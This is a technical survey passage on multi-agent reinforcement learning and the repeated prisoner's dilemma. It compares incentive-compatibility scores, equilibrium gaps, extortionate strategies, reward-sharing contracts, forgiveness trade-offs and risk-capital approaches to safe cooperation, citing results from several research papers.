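Suppose a painting goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values it at 80 can't do better than bidding 80. A higher bid would only add wins at prices above 80, and a lower one would only give up wins at prices below 80, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy.

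Now suppose there are two bidders, the higher one wins and pays half of its own bid, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A bidder with value v who bids b beats a truthful rival with probability b/100 and then gains v − b/2. The expected gain, b(v − b/2)/100, is highest when b = v, so bidding truthfully is best against a truthful rival. But this auction has only the Bayesian property, because a bidder with a value of 80 who knows that the rival will bid 20 does better to bid 21 and pay 10.50 than to bid 80 and pay 40.

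To apply the idea to a policy X, treat X as the rules and always-cooperate (C) as the behaviour they prescribe. Full incentive compatibility would then require

S₂(X, C) ≥ S₂(X, Y) for every policy Y.

The IC score tests this for only one Y, the defector D. In larger groups, Le Gléau and colleagues place one outsider among N − 1 users of X, so they also assume, as in the Bayesian version, that everyone else already follows the rules.

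*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that incentive compatibility, as defined for auctions, does not generally apply to learning agents, for three reasons. Everyone may already know the payoffs of a social dilemma, so there is nothing private to report. An agent's preferences are its reward function, which the designer may be changing during training. And researchers often simulate these agents to study how behaviour develops, whether or not it settles into an equilibrium. The first two reasons concern truthful reporting. Even when agents have no private information, one can still ask the broader question of whether an agent does best by following the prescribed behaviour.

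### Tit-for-two-tats

Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a constant defector earns 5 in each of the first two rounds and 1 in each of the other eight, 18 in total, while a cooperator earns 30. The IC score is therefore +12, not far below the +16 of tit-for-tat (TFT).

But a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliates. This partner earns 5 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 40, and tit-for-two-tats earns 15. The partner can raise its total to 42 by also defecting in the last round.

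Working backward from the last round gives the best reply to each policy. The last column below shows how much more the best reply earns than constant cooperation.

| Policy | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | IC score | Best reply earns | Gain over cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 14 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Grim | 30 | 14 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 30 | 30 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
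| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 18 | 12 | 42 | 12 |
| Gullible | 30 | 14 | 16 | 48 | 18 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | −20 | 50 | 20 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

A strategy's incentive compatibility (IC) score can be a poor guide to how easily a partner can exploit it. Win-stay-lose-shift has an IC score of 0, which suggests that it gives a partner no reason to cooperate, but a partner can earn at most 2 points more than a cooperator would with it, the same limit as with tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats has a much better score, even though it is far easier to exploit.

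Longer matches make the problem worse. Over a hundred rounds, the IC score of tit-for-two-tats rises to 192, but the gain from exploiting it rises to 102. The gain from exploiting TFT stays at 2.

### The last round

Those 2 points come from defecting in the last round, when TFT can no longer retaliate. Programming TFT to defect in round ten as well doesn't remove the incentive to defect, because a partner that knew about the change would defect in round nine too, earning 30 points instead of 28. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as in any game with a known end.

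Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their Coins agents on games that ended at random, after 500 steps on average, but scored them in matches of fixed length to make payoffs easier to compare. Their C and D policies for Coins take only the current board as input, so their actions can't depend on how many steps remain. A partner that kept track of the steps could have defected in the last few, and the IC score would not have reflected this.

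### Switching to another algorithm

By DiGiovanni and Zell's definition, two policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. The smallest such ε, called the equilibrium gap, is game theorists' standard measure of the most a player can gain by deviating. Over ten rounds, the gap is 2 for a pair of TFT players and 12 for a pair playing tit-for-two-tats.

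Two constant defectors have an equilibrium gap of 0, because neither can gain by switching, and an IC score of −10. A small equilibrium gap means that players have little reason to change their policies, even if those policies are bad for both. The IC score at least compares cooperation with defection, so it can't be high for a policy that rewards only defection.

When agents keep learning, the relevant deviation is a change of learning algorithm. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure the temptation with a rationality ratio:

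U₁(A′, A) / U₁(A, A)

Here U₁ is player 1's long-run average payoff, A is the algorithm that both players are supposed to use, and A′ is what player 1 uses instead. An algorithm is c-rational if the ratio is at most c for every alternative in every game, and perfectly rational if c = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-two-tats has a ratio of 4/3, because a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 4 points a round instead of 3. TFT and always-defect both have a ratio of 1.

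The ratio requires positive payoffs, and it depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's incentives and leaves the equilibrium gap the same, but it lowers the ratio for tit-for-two-tats from 4/3 to 14/13.

Bajaj and colleagues prove that two classic learning algorithms have no upper limit on this ratio. In fictitious play, an agent chooses the best reply to its partner's past mix of moves. In regret matching, it favours moves that would have earned more in the past. A small game shows how a player can exploit either one. Player 1's payoff comes first:

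| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | 1, 2 | 101, 1 |
| **Player 1: Down** | 0.5, 1 | 100, 2 |

Up earns player 1 more than Down, whatever player 2 plays. If both players use fictitious play, player 1 settles on Up, player 2 learns to answer with Left, and player 1 earns 1 per round. If player 1 instead plays Down every round, player 2 learns to play Right and player 1 earns 100 per round. Raising the two large payoffs makes the ratio between these earnings as large as we like.

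This is a case of what *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls steering. A no-regret learner can be exploited because it adapts to its opponent's play. Under mild assumptions, a player facing such a learner can earn nearly as much as if it announced its mix of moves in advance and let the learner respond.

Up and Left form a Nash equilibrium, so two learners that settle there pass the usual test of success. Clifton and Riché argue in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* that this test is not enough. They distinguish the base game, which the agents play, from the learning game, in which each user chooses a learning algorithm for their agent. A learning equilibrium, a term they take from Brafman and Tennenholtz, is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game, so no user can gain by switching algorithms. In the example above, player 1's user can gain 99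 points a round by switching.

Designers may face this temptation even when they can adjust only one parameter of a common algorithm. In a route-choice game, *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) let designers choose how fast their agents learned or how often they explored. Whatever value they all used, at least one designer would want to switch, so the value that was best for the group was not incentive compatible.

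Bajaj and colleagues and Clifton and Riché both add punishment to a learning algorithm. In Bajaj and colleagues' version, each agent follows fictitious play or regret matching until it detects its partner doing something else. It then holds the partner to the lowest payoff it can. Following the algorithm is best if its payoff is at least as high as the payoff from being punished. Clifton and Riché divide time into blocks, and their agents punish a defection for only one block. They prove that this gives a learning equilibrium with high total welfare, assuming, among other things, that both agents learn their cooperative and punishing policies accurately enough.

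These results depend on detecting a partner that deviates. Bajaj and colleagues' agents see each other's moves and payoffs, and Clifton and Riché's agents can check which algorithm their partner is following. Shah and Marden (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that when players see only their own moves and rewards, no algorithm that always maximises total welfare removes the incentive to switch to another algorithm.

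Clifton and Riché also tested agents that had to infer from a partner's moves whether it was using the cooperative algorithm. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate. When one was paired with an ordinary selfish learner, it recognised and punished the learner's defections. This protected the agent, but the learner did not learn to cooperate, and the pair ended up in mutual defection.

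### Training a selfish partner

In Coins, nobody can compute the best reply by working backward, so Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a stronger test than the IC score. They fixed one player's policy (the Teacher) and trained a new agent (the Learner) against it to maximise the Learner's own reward. The Learner could adopt any behaviour that its network could represent and that it could learn through training.

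With C as the Teacher, the Learner learned to exploit it. With D, the Learner also became selfish, though slowly. The Learner learned to cooperate only when the Teacher used approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), and both players then earned more than they did with D as the Teacher. This is much better evidence about incentives than amTFT's IC score in Coins, where a cooperating partner earned 65 and a defecting one 32. That score compares only those two partners, so one that stole coins now and then could still have earned more, say 70.

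The test succeeded only in Coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried it in Pong, where the threat of punishment works only if the Learner gives enough weight to distant rewards, but their training method was unstable under that condition. The modest IC score in Pong is therefore not supported by a successful test of this kind.

Even in Coins, the Learner may have missed profitable ways to cheat. The original Coins agents had no memory, and if the Learner used the same kind of network, it could not plan a defection around what it had done a few steps earlier. Against tit-for-two-tats, for example, a partner without memory earns at most 3.30 points a round, by defecting at random about 29% of the time, while a partner that remembers its last move can earn 4 by alternating between cooperation and defection.

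The threshold that keeps amTFT from punishing harmless differences also lets a dishonest partner gain a little by defecting before punishment starts. A Learner that cooperates most of the time may still be gaining this way, so its return should be compared with a cooperator's.

Resisting exploitation is easier than making a selfish learner cooperate. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) discusses a 2020 algorithm by Jacq and colleagues for what they called "foolproof" cooperation. The algorithm mostly avoided exploitation by a standard learner, but produced cooperation only when several copies of it played together. Such an algorithm could score well on efficiency and safety but fail the Learner test.

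### Extortion

A policy can also pass the Learner test by making cooperation the partner's best choice and taking most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of such policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. They belong to a class called zero-determinant strategies, which look only at the previous round, yet can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. In one example, the extorter's gain above the mutual-defection payoff is always three times its partner's:

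(extorter's average − 1) = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

The second column shows the probability that the extorter cooperates. The third column shows that probability minus the extorter's previous move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round (extorter, partner) | Chance of cooperating next | Change | Extorter's payoff − 1 | Partner's payoff − 1 | Extorter's gain − 3 × partner's |
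|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the last column. Over a long match, the changes average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The last column therefore averages zero too, so the extorter's average gain is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

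Against a constant defector, the extorter soon defects every round and both players earn 1 a round, so the extorter's long-run safety score is 0. Against a constant cooperator, the extorter cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The cooperator earns 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 a round, and the extorter earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. The extorter's IC score is 1.91 − 1 = +0.91 a round, compared with +2 for TFT over a long match.

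The extorter also satisfies the full requirement that no partner can do better than C. In every outcome, three times the extorter's payoff plus twice the partner's is at most 15. Together with the 3-to-1 rule, this means no partner can average more than 21/11 (about 1.91), which is what a cooperator gets. Replacing the IC score with a search over every possible partner would show that tit-for-two-tats fails this requirement, but it would give the extorter a perfect result.

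Efficiency does reveal the problem. Two extorters eventually both defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so their long-run average payoff is 1, the same as for two constant defectors. This weakness also matters in evolving populations, where extorters meet each other more often as they spread. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reviews work showing that extortionate policies are unstable in such populations.

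A partner can refuse to be extorted by always defecting, but this lowers its own reward by 0.91 points a round and the extorter's by 2.73. A partner that cares only about its own reward has no reason to do this once the extorter's policy is fixed.

Learning agents can learn to extort their partners without being programmed to. Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against many simple policies, until it learned to work out the best reply to its current partner during a game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first into cooperating on unequal terms. This worked because the frozen agent still adapted to its partner but could not change how it adapted. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

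### Contracts

Designers can change the payoffs instead of looking for a policy that makes cooperation worthwhile. In Yang and colleagues' work, a central planner learns how much extra reward to give agents for behaviour that helps the group. In Escape Room, one of their test games, an agent gets 10 points for going through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1 point. An extra reward of slightly more than 1 point for pulling the lever is enough to make a selfish agent do it.

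In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents agree to transfer reward between them. One agent proposes a contract that sets the transfers according to what the agents do, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, and the agents remain free to choose any action.

In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. A contract makes each defector pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then gives −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also gives −1.5, which is better than the −2 from also defecting. With the contract, cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does, as the strong form of incentive compatibility requires. Both players also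 prefer to sign, because without the contract they would each get −2.

The contract has to be binding. If gifts are voluntary, a player has no selfish reason to send one once its partner has cooperated. Christoffersen and colleagues note that the option to give gifts does not change a game's Nash equilibria.

They also prove that if all the agents can observe the whole game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. Subgame-perfect means that the players' policies are best replies from every state, which rules out empty threats. In experiments with Clean-up and Harvest, agents using their training method for contracts came close to or beat the total reward of a single controller running all the agents.

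As with extortion, however, one player can take nearly all the benefit even when cooperation is everyone's best choice. The proposer can add a fee for signing the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fee of 1 point leaves the proposer with 0 and its partner with −2, which is what the partner would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem implies that the proposer always captures the whole gain this way, and they acknowledge that this may be unfair.

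### How much self-interest agents can keep

A simpler contract has every agent give away a fixed share of its reward, whatever anyone does. If each of n agents keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, agent i ends up with

Rᵢ′ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

The largest share that still makes cooperation everyone's best choice is the measure that Willis and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the price of anarchy. They call it the self-interest level, s*. At exactly this share, an agent may be indifferent, and any smaller share settles the matter. In a two-player game with the usual payoffs, s has to satisfy two conditions:

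- Greed: s·T + (1 − s)·S ≤ R, so that exploiting a cooperator doesn't pay.
- Fear: s·S + (1 − s)·T ≥ P, so that cooperating with a defector is no worse than defecting.

With Axelrod's payoffs, greed sets the limit at the 0.6 given earlier, while the limit from fear alone would be 0.8. In Willis and colleagues' own prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, greed and fear both give a limit of 0.75. With the payoffs given earlier, Chicken and Stag Hunt both have a level of 2/3, set by greed in Chicken and by fear in Stag Hunt.

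Sharing rewards also solves the last-round problem. If two players with Axelrod's payoffs each keep half of their rewards and give the rest to the other, defecting against a cooperator earns 2.5 and cooperating earns 3 in every round, including the last. Willis and colleagues point out that the self-interest level is therefore the same for one round as for any known number of rounds. Even always-cooperate, whose IC score over ten rounds is normally −20, now scores 30 − 25 = +5. The policy is the same in both cases, so an IC score depends on the payoffs as well as the policy.

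Choosing who shares with whom can let agents keep more of their own rewards. Suppose three players stand in a circle, and each can either gain 1 by defecting or give 3 to the next player by cooperating. If everyone shares equally with both others, each can keep at most 3/5 of their reward for cooperation to remain worthwhile. If each player shares only with the one whose choice affects their reward, they can keep 3/4. Like graph-based TFT, this arrangement works even though no player can directly return the help they receive.

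The calculation requires a payoff table, but Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended it to games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Their formal definition compares a set of cooperative policies with a set of defecting ones, much as the IC score compares C with D. To estimate the self-interest level, however, they trained agents and let them find their own behaviour.

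They first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding the others gradually. They then made the agents share more and more, training them further at each step. The estimate is the largest share kept at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they found. Starting from selfish agents makes the test harder, because the agents have to abandon habits that suited them before. The table gives average total rewards over five training runs with seven agents:

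| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is at least 0.29 and below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, and at least 0.25 and below 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent that keeps 0.25 of its reward gives 0.125 to each of the six others, so an apple it eats is worth twice as much to it as one that another agent eats. The lowest possible level with seven agents is 1/7, or about 0.14, at which each agent gives equal weight to everyone's reward.

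In Clean Up, sharing changed how the agents divided the work. Before sharing began, three agents would clean the river at the start and leave as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, in one recorded run, one of them cleaned full time, picked no apples and relied on its share of what the others picked.

The Clean Up estimate depends on the choice of significance threshold. The researchers counted a total as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been at least 0.29, which is the estimate for Commons Harvest, so the ranking of the two games is uncertain. The drop in Commons Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33 is much clearer, with a p-value of 0.01.

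The method also measures success by the best total that the agents learned to reach, which may be well below what is possible. In Commons Harvest, seven agents sharing their rewards still collected less than one agent had collected alone. The amount of sharing needed also depends on how the agents start. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had learned the game alone and had never met a selfish partner, the group learned to cooperate even when its members kept slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated level, though it took longer. The estimate is thus better understood as how much sharing is needed to get a selfish group to start cooperating.

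A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma, although it looked like one. Red mushrooms give 1 point to the agent that eats them, while green ones give 2 points divided among all five agents. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore does better by eating green. Agents that began training in the full group nevertheless ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones came too many steps later for them to learn the connection.

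## How the three measures trade off

In a long prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, tit-for-tat (TFT) comes close to a perfect score on all three measures. Accidental defections make this much harder. An agent that forgives them keeps cooperation going, but it loses more to deliberate defectors and gives its partner less reason to cooperate.

Generous TFT reduces this choice to a single number. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates, as TFT does. After its partner defects, it still cooperates with probability g. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its long-run scores per round are easy to derive:

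- **Safety:** Against a constant defector, generous TFT earns 0 in a share g of the rounds and 1 in the rest, or 1 − g on average. Two defectors earn 1 each, so the safety score is −g.
- **IC:** The defector earns 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g, while a constant cooperator would earn 3. The incentive compatibility (IC) score is therefore 2 − 4g.

Forgiveness lowers both scores, and at g = 1/2 a partner earns as much by always defecting as by always cooperating.

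The benefit appears in self-play. If each player occasionally makes the opposite move from the one it intended, a single mistake sets two cooperating TFT players retaliating in turn. The next mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting, and returning to cooperation from mutual defection takes at least two more mistakes. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half retaliating in turn and a quarter defecting, so each player averages 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players moving at random would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change this average, but the pair takes longer to reach it.

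For generous TFT, let e be the chance of a mistake and q = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e the chance of cooperating after a defection. Each player cooperates in a share c = q/(q + e) of rounds. Over a long match, the two players' moves in each round are independent, so each player earns 1 + 3c − c² on average. The table's efficiency column uses a mistake rate of 1%. The other columns ignore mistakes, which changes the safety and IC scores by about a tenth of a point at most.

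| Forgiveness g | Efficiency (per player) | Safety | IC | Best reply earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 2.25 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | −0.10 | 1.60 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | −0.50 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 2.99 | −1 | −2 | 5 |

Most of the efficiency gain comes from the first small increase in forgiveness. Raising g from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.66 points of efficiency and lowers safety by 0.10. Raising it further to 1/3 adds only 0.06 points of efficiency, lowers safety by another 0.23, and removes more than half of the remaining incentive to cooperate.

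Cooperation is a best reply only if forgiveness, g, is at most 1/3. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns an average of (5 + 3g)/2 per round, which exceeds the 3 it would earn by always cooperating when g is above 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the IC score is still positive even though a partner can do better by defecting every other round.

An agent needs less forgiveness when mistakes are rarer. With one mistake in 10,000 moves, a g of 0.01 is enough for an efficiency of 2.99, a safety score of −0.01 and an IC score of 1.96. So the trade-off comes from mistakes and nearly disappears without them. A short test can also hide the trade-off, because at a mistake rate of 1% per player, most ten-round matches contain no mistakes and TFT looks as efficient as its generous version.

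How much a strategy can forgive without being exploited also depends on how valuable cooperation is. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, cooperation remains a best reply as long as the probability g of forgiving a defection is at most 1 − c/b. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly finds that forgiveness is essential when players make mistakes, but that others can exploit it when cooperation isn't valuable enough.

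More noise doesn't always call for more forgiveness. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) studied players who sometimes treat one partner according to what another has just done. With one constant defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid and the other 24 players using TFT, defection spread until nobody cooperated. When the 24 used generous TFT with g = 1/3, only the defector's neighbours lost much. The level of forgiveness that gave cooperators the largest lead over the defector was zero without such mix-ups, rose as they became more common, then fell again. It fell because, once players could no longer stop defection from spreading, they did better by keeping the defector's earnings low.

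### Telling a mistake from a defection

Generous TFT forgives at random because it can't tell an accident from an attempt to exploit it. A rule with a longer memory sometimes can. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meet two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** As mistakes become very rare, two players using the rule cooperate in almost every round.
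- **Defensibility:** No partner, however long its memory, earns a higher long-run average than the player using the rule.

Defensibility compares a player with its partner, while the safety score compares the player with a defector. In this game, though, a defensible rule also guarantees the security level of 1. In every outcome, adding four times a player's payoff to its partner's gives at least 5. If the player earns at least as much as its partner, five times its payoff must also be at least 5, so it earns at least 1.

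None of the 16 deterministic rules that look back one round is both efficient and defensible. Of the 65,536 that look back two rounds, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. Among rules that look back three rounds, about 7 trillion are both, but that is still fewer than one in two million.

*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes one of the eight, a strategy that normally plays TFT but, after defecting by mistake, does the opposite of what TFT would do until cooperation returns. Murase and Baek's own example, CAPRI, bases each move on the last three rounds and needs only two rounds to recover from a mistake. A player that has defected by mistake cooperates in the next round while its partner punishes it once, and then both cooperate. If the partner won't accept punishment, CAPRI defects and returns to cooperation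 only after particular patterns of moves.

Accepting punishment distinguishes an accident from exploitation, so a rule can be both forgiving and safe. But both players have to know who defected. That is a reasonable assumption when a player makes the wrong move by accident, and less reasonable for a learned agent, which often errs by misjudging its partner. The agent then punishes its partner for something the partner didn't do, and the partner has no reason to accept the punishment.

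### Thresholds and punishments in learned policies

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) has two settings that control this trade-off. The first is the threshold for punishing a partner. Raising it reduces false alarms but permits more defection. The second, as Lerer and Peysakhovich explain, sets how much a partner must lose relative to what it gained by defecting. Raising it deters defection better but makes a false alarm more harmful.

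The prisoner's dilemma shows how large these effects are. An agent that answers each defection with k rounds of defection has the same safety and IC scores as generous TFT with g = 1/(k + 1), because a constant defector exploits it once every k + 1 rounds. Two rounds of punishment give a safety score of −0.33 and an IC score of 0.67, while nine rounds give −0.10 and 1.60. But if the agent punishes an innocent partner, and the partner defects until the punishment ends, both lose 2 points a round. Each loses 4 points in total with two rounds of punishment and 18 with nine.

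In the four-player game Collect, Le Gléau and colleagues varied a similar setting in graph-based TFT, the "incentive" term that makes each agent slightly more generous than its partner. They compared three versions:

- **Constant:** The incentive stays at 0.3.
- **Adaptive:** The incentive shrinks when the partner cooperates less than the agent does, and grows when it cooperates more.
- **Adaptive and random:** In one step out of ten, on average, the incentive also gets an extra 0.3.

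In these tests the researchers told the agents who was cooperating with whom. The last row gives the third version's scores when it had to work this out from the other agents' actions. Scores are multiplied by 100 and come from three runs.

| Version | Pairs: efficiency | Pairs: safety | Pairs: IC | Circle: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 66.7 ± 1.3 | −6.6 ± 3.1 | 2.1 ± 4.0 | 64.5 ± 1.7 |
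| Adaptive | 62.7 ± 1.3 | 0.6 ± 1.7 | 14.7 ± 2.1 | 61.3 ± 3.1 |
| Adaptive and random | 62.8 ± 3.5 | −0.4 ± 0.5 | 14.5 ± 2.0 | 64.9 ± 3.2 |
| Adaptive and random, with detection | 59.9 ± 4.6 | −13.2 ± 1.4 | −7.7 ± 2.9 | 57.9 ± 2.0 |

The constant version behaves much like generous TFT with g = 0.3. Against a steady defector, its cooperation settles at 0.3, so it should lose about 30% of what the unconditional cooperator loses. This would give a safety score of about −4.6, which is within the margin of error of the measured −6.6. Making the incentive adaptive removes this loss and raises the IC score from 2.1 to 14.7, but lowers efficiency by 4 points.

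Le Gléau and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that the random term restores efficiency without harming safety. Efficiency went from 62.7 to 62.8 in pairs. In the circle it rose by 3.6 points, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3.

Le Gléau and colleagues also prove that, in the graph-based prisoner's dilemma, the adaptive version, without the random term, can be both efficient and safe in the long run. A circle of such agents approaches full cooperation, and an agent facing a constant defector eventually stops cooperating if the adaptive term is strong enough. In both proofs, the agents know exactly how much the others have cooperated.

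When agents had to detect cooperation for themselves, the scores in pairs followed the same pattern as in the circle. Efficiency fell from 62.8 to 59.9, less than the margin of error. But the IC score fell from 14.5 to −7.7, and safety fell from −0.4 to −13.2, nearly as low as the unconditional cooperator's. An agent playing with its own copies meets no defectors, so failing to recognise them does no harm. Self-play results alone would therefore show almost no difference between an agent that protects itself and one that doesn't.

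*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* calls an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. In Collect, the agents had a workable rule for responding to such evidence but couldn't read the evidence reliably.

Punishment can also use up time that the group needs for work. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* trained an agent to estimate how its actions affect its partner, and to learn one policy that helps the partner and another that harms it. In the first test, the agent always used the helpful policy against PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. It earned 0.7 a round and PPO earned 3.7. When the agent could switch to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps after its partner failed to cooperate, PPO learned to cooperate, and the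 pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6.

The results were different in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Clean-up in which an agent can zap the other out of play for five steps:

| PPO's partner | Total reward | Dirt that PPO cleaned | Zaps the partner attempted in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always helpful | 18 ± 5 | 160 ± 90 | 31,000 ± 18,000 |
| Switching | 16 ± 2 | 189 ± 22 | 60,000 ± 29,000 |

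Switching may have made PPO do more of the unrewarded cleaning, but the pair earned slightly less in total. With five runs and such wide margins, neither difference is certain. The direction makes sense, though, since a zapped player can't clean.

### Starting small

Even without noise, some conflict between safety and cooperation remains, because some agent has to cooperate first. TFT risks 1 point in its opening round. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* that a much smaller risk can be enough. Their agent has a budget, called its risk capital, that limits how far it may fall below its security level. Anything it earns above that level is added to the budget, and it can risk these gains on further cooperation.

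For example, suppose that cooperation is graded from 0 to 1 and the payoffs are Axelrod's. The agent is willing to lose 0.01 points in total, and its partner starts at 0 and then copies the agent's last level. In round one the agent cooperates at a level of 0.01 and loses 0.01 points. In round two it defects while the partner returns the 0.01, so it earns 0.04 points above its security level. It can then cooperate at a level of 0.04 in round three, 0.16 in round five and 0.64 in round seven, and fully from round nine. Whenever the partner stops responding, the agent has lost no more than 0.01 points overall. If the agent were willing to lose only 0.0001 points, full cooperation would begin in round 15.

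Roman and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, what the agent loses by being careful is lost in the early rounds, and beyond a certain point the loss no longer grows with the length of the match. One assumption is that the partner responds to how likely the agent was to cooperate, even if the agent ended up defecting. This is a strong assumption when cooperation is all or nothing, because an agent that cooperates with a probability of 1% will usually defect, and a partner that sees only that move sees no cooperation to reciprocate.

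ARCTIC agents, which are neural networks trained on this principle, played 100-round games with payoffs between 0 and 1 per round. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection earns each player 25 in total and mutual cooperation earns each 75. Two ARCTIC agents earned 34.1 each with no starting capital and 45.4 each with a starting capital of 1. Against a defector, the starting capital reduced ARCTIC's return only from 24.8 to 24.6. The added risk was therefore small, but even with the starting capital, the agents achieved only about two-fifths of the possible gain from cooperation.

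In Stag Hunt, where fear is the only reason to defect, the starting capital made a much bigger difference. The incentive compatibility scores below use a trained partner that almost always cooperated instead of one that always cooperates.

| Agent in Stag Hunt | Efficiency (per player) | Safety | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selfish learner | 99.5 | −24.9 | 24.5 |
| ARCTIC, no starting capital | 27.0 | −0.2 | 52.9 |
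| ARCTIC, starting capital of 1 | 73.4 | −0.4 | 56.2 |
| Defector | 25.0 | 0 | −24.7 |

The ordinary learner cooperates almost perfectly with its copies and loses nearly everything to a defector. ARCTIC with starting capital gives up about a quarter of that efficiency and avoids almost all of the loss. But it protects the agent only up to the security level, and Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a partner could still push the agent into accepting an unfair share just above that level.

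### A limit on learning to cooperate

An agent that starts small still needs to know what cooperation looks like. Loftin and Oliehoek's *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* asks what happens if it has to find this out from the partner. In their setting, a learner, Alice, plays a game repeatedly for ever with a partner, Bob. The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

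- Alice knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not Bob's strategy, and Bob may adapt to what she does.
- Bob always forgives. If Alice settles on one move for good, her long-run average depends only on that move and not on anything she did earlier. This rules out partners like Grim.
- Alice's regret is the difference between her long-run average and what the best single move would have earned her if she had played it from the start, with Bob responding to it.

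For every N of at least 3, there is a game with N moves per player in which any learning algorithm has regret of at least about ½ × ((N − 2)/N)² against some forgiving partner. This lower bound is about 0.06 for three moves and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of moves grows.

The proof uses a game in which both players try to choose the same move. Alice earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If her algorithm always settles on one move eventually, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her only if she settled on the move she was least likely to choose. If her algorithm never stops switching, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each move and waits that long before matching her, so she nearly always switches before he starts. For algorithms that might do either, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments.

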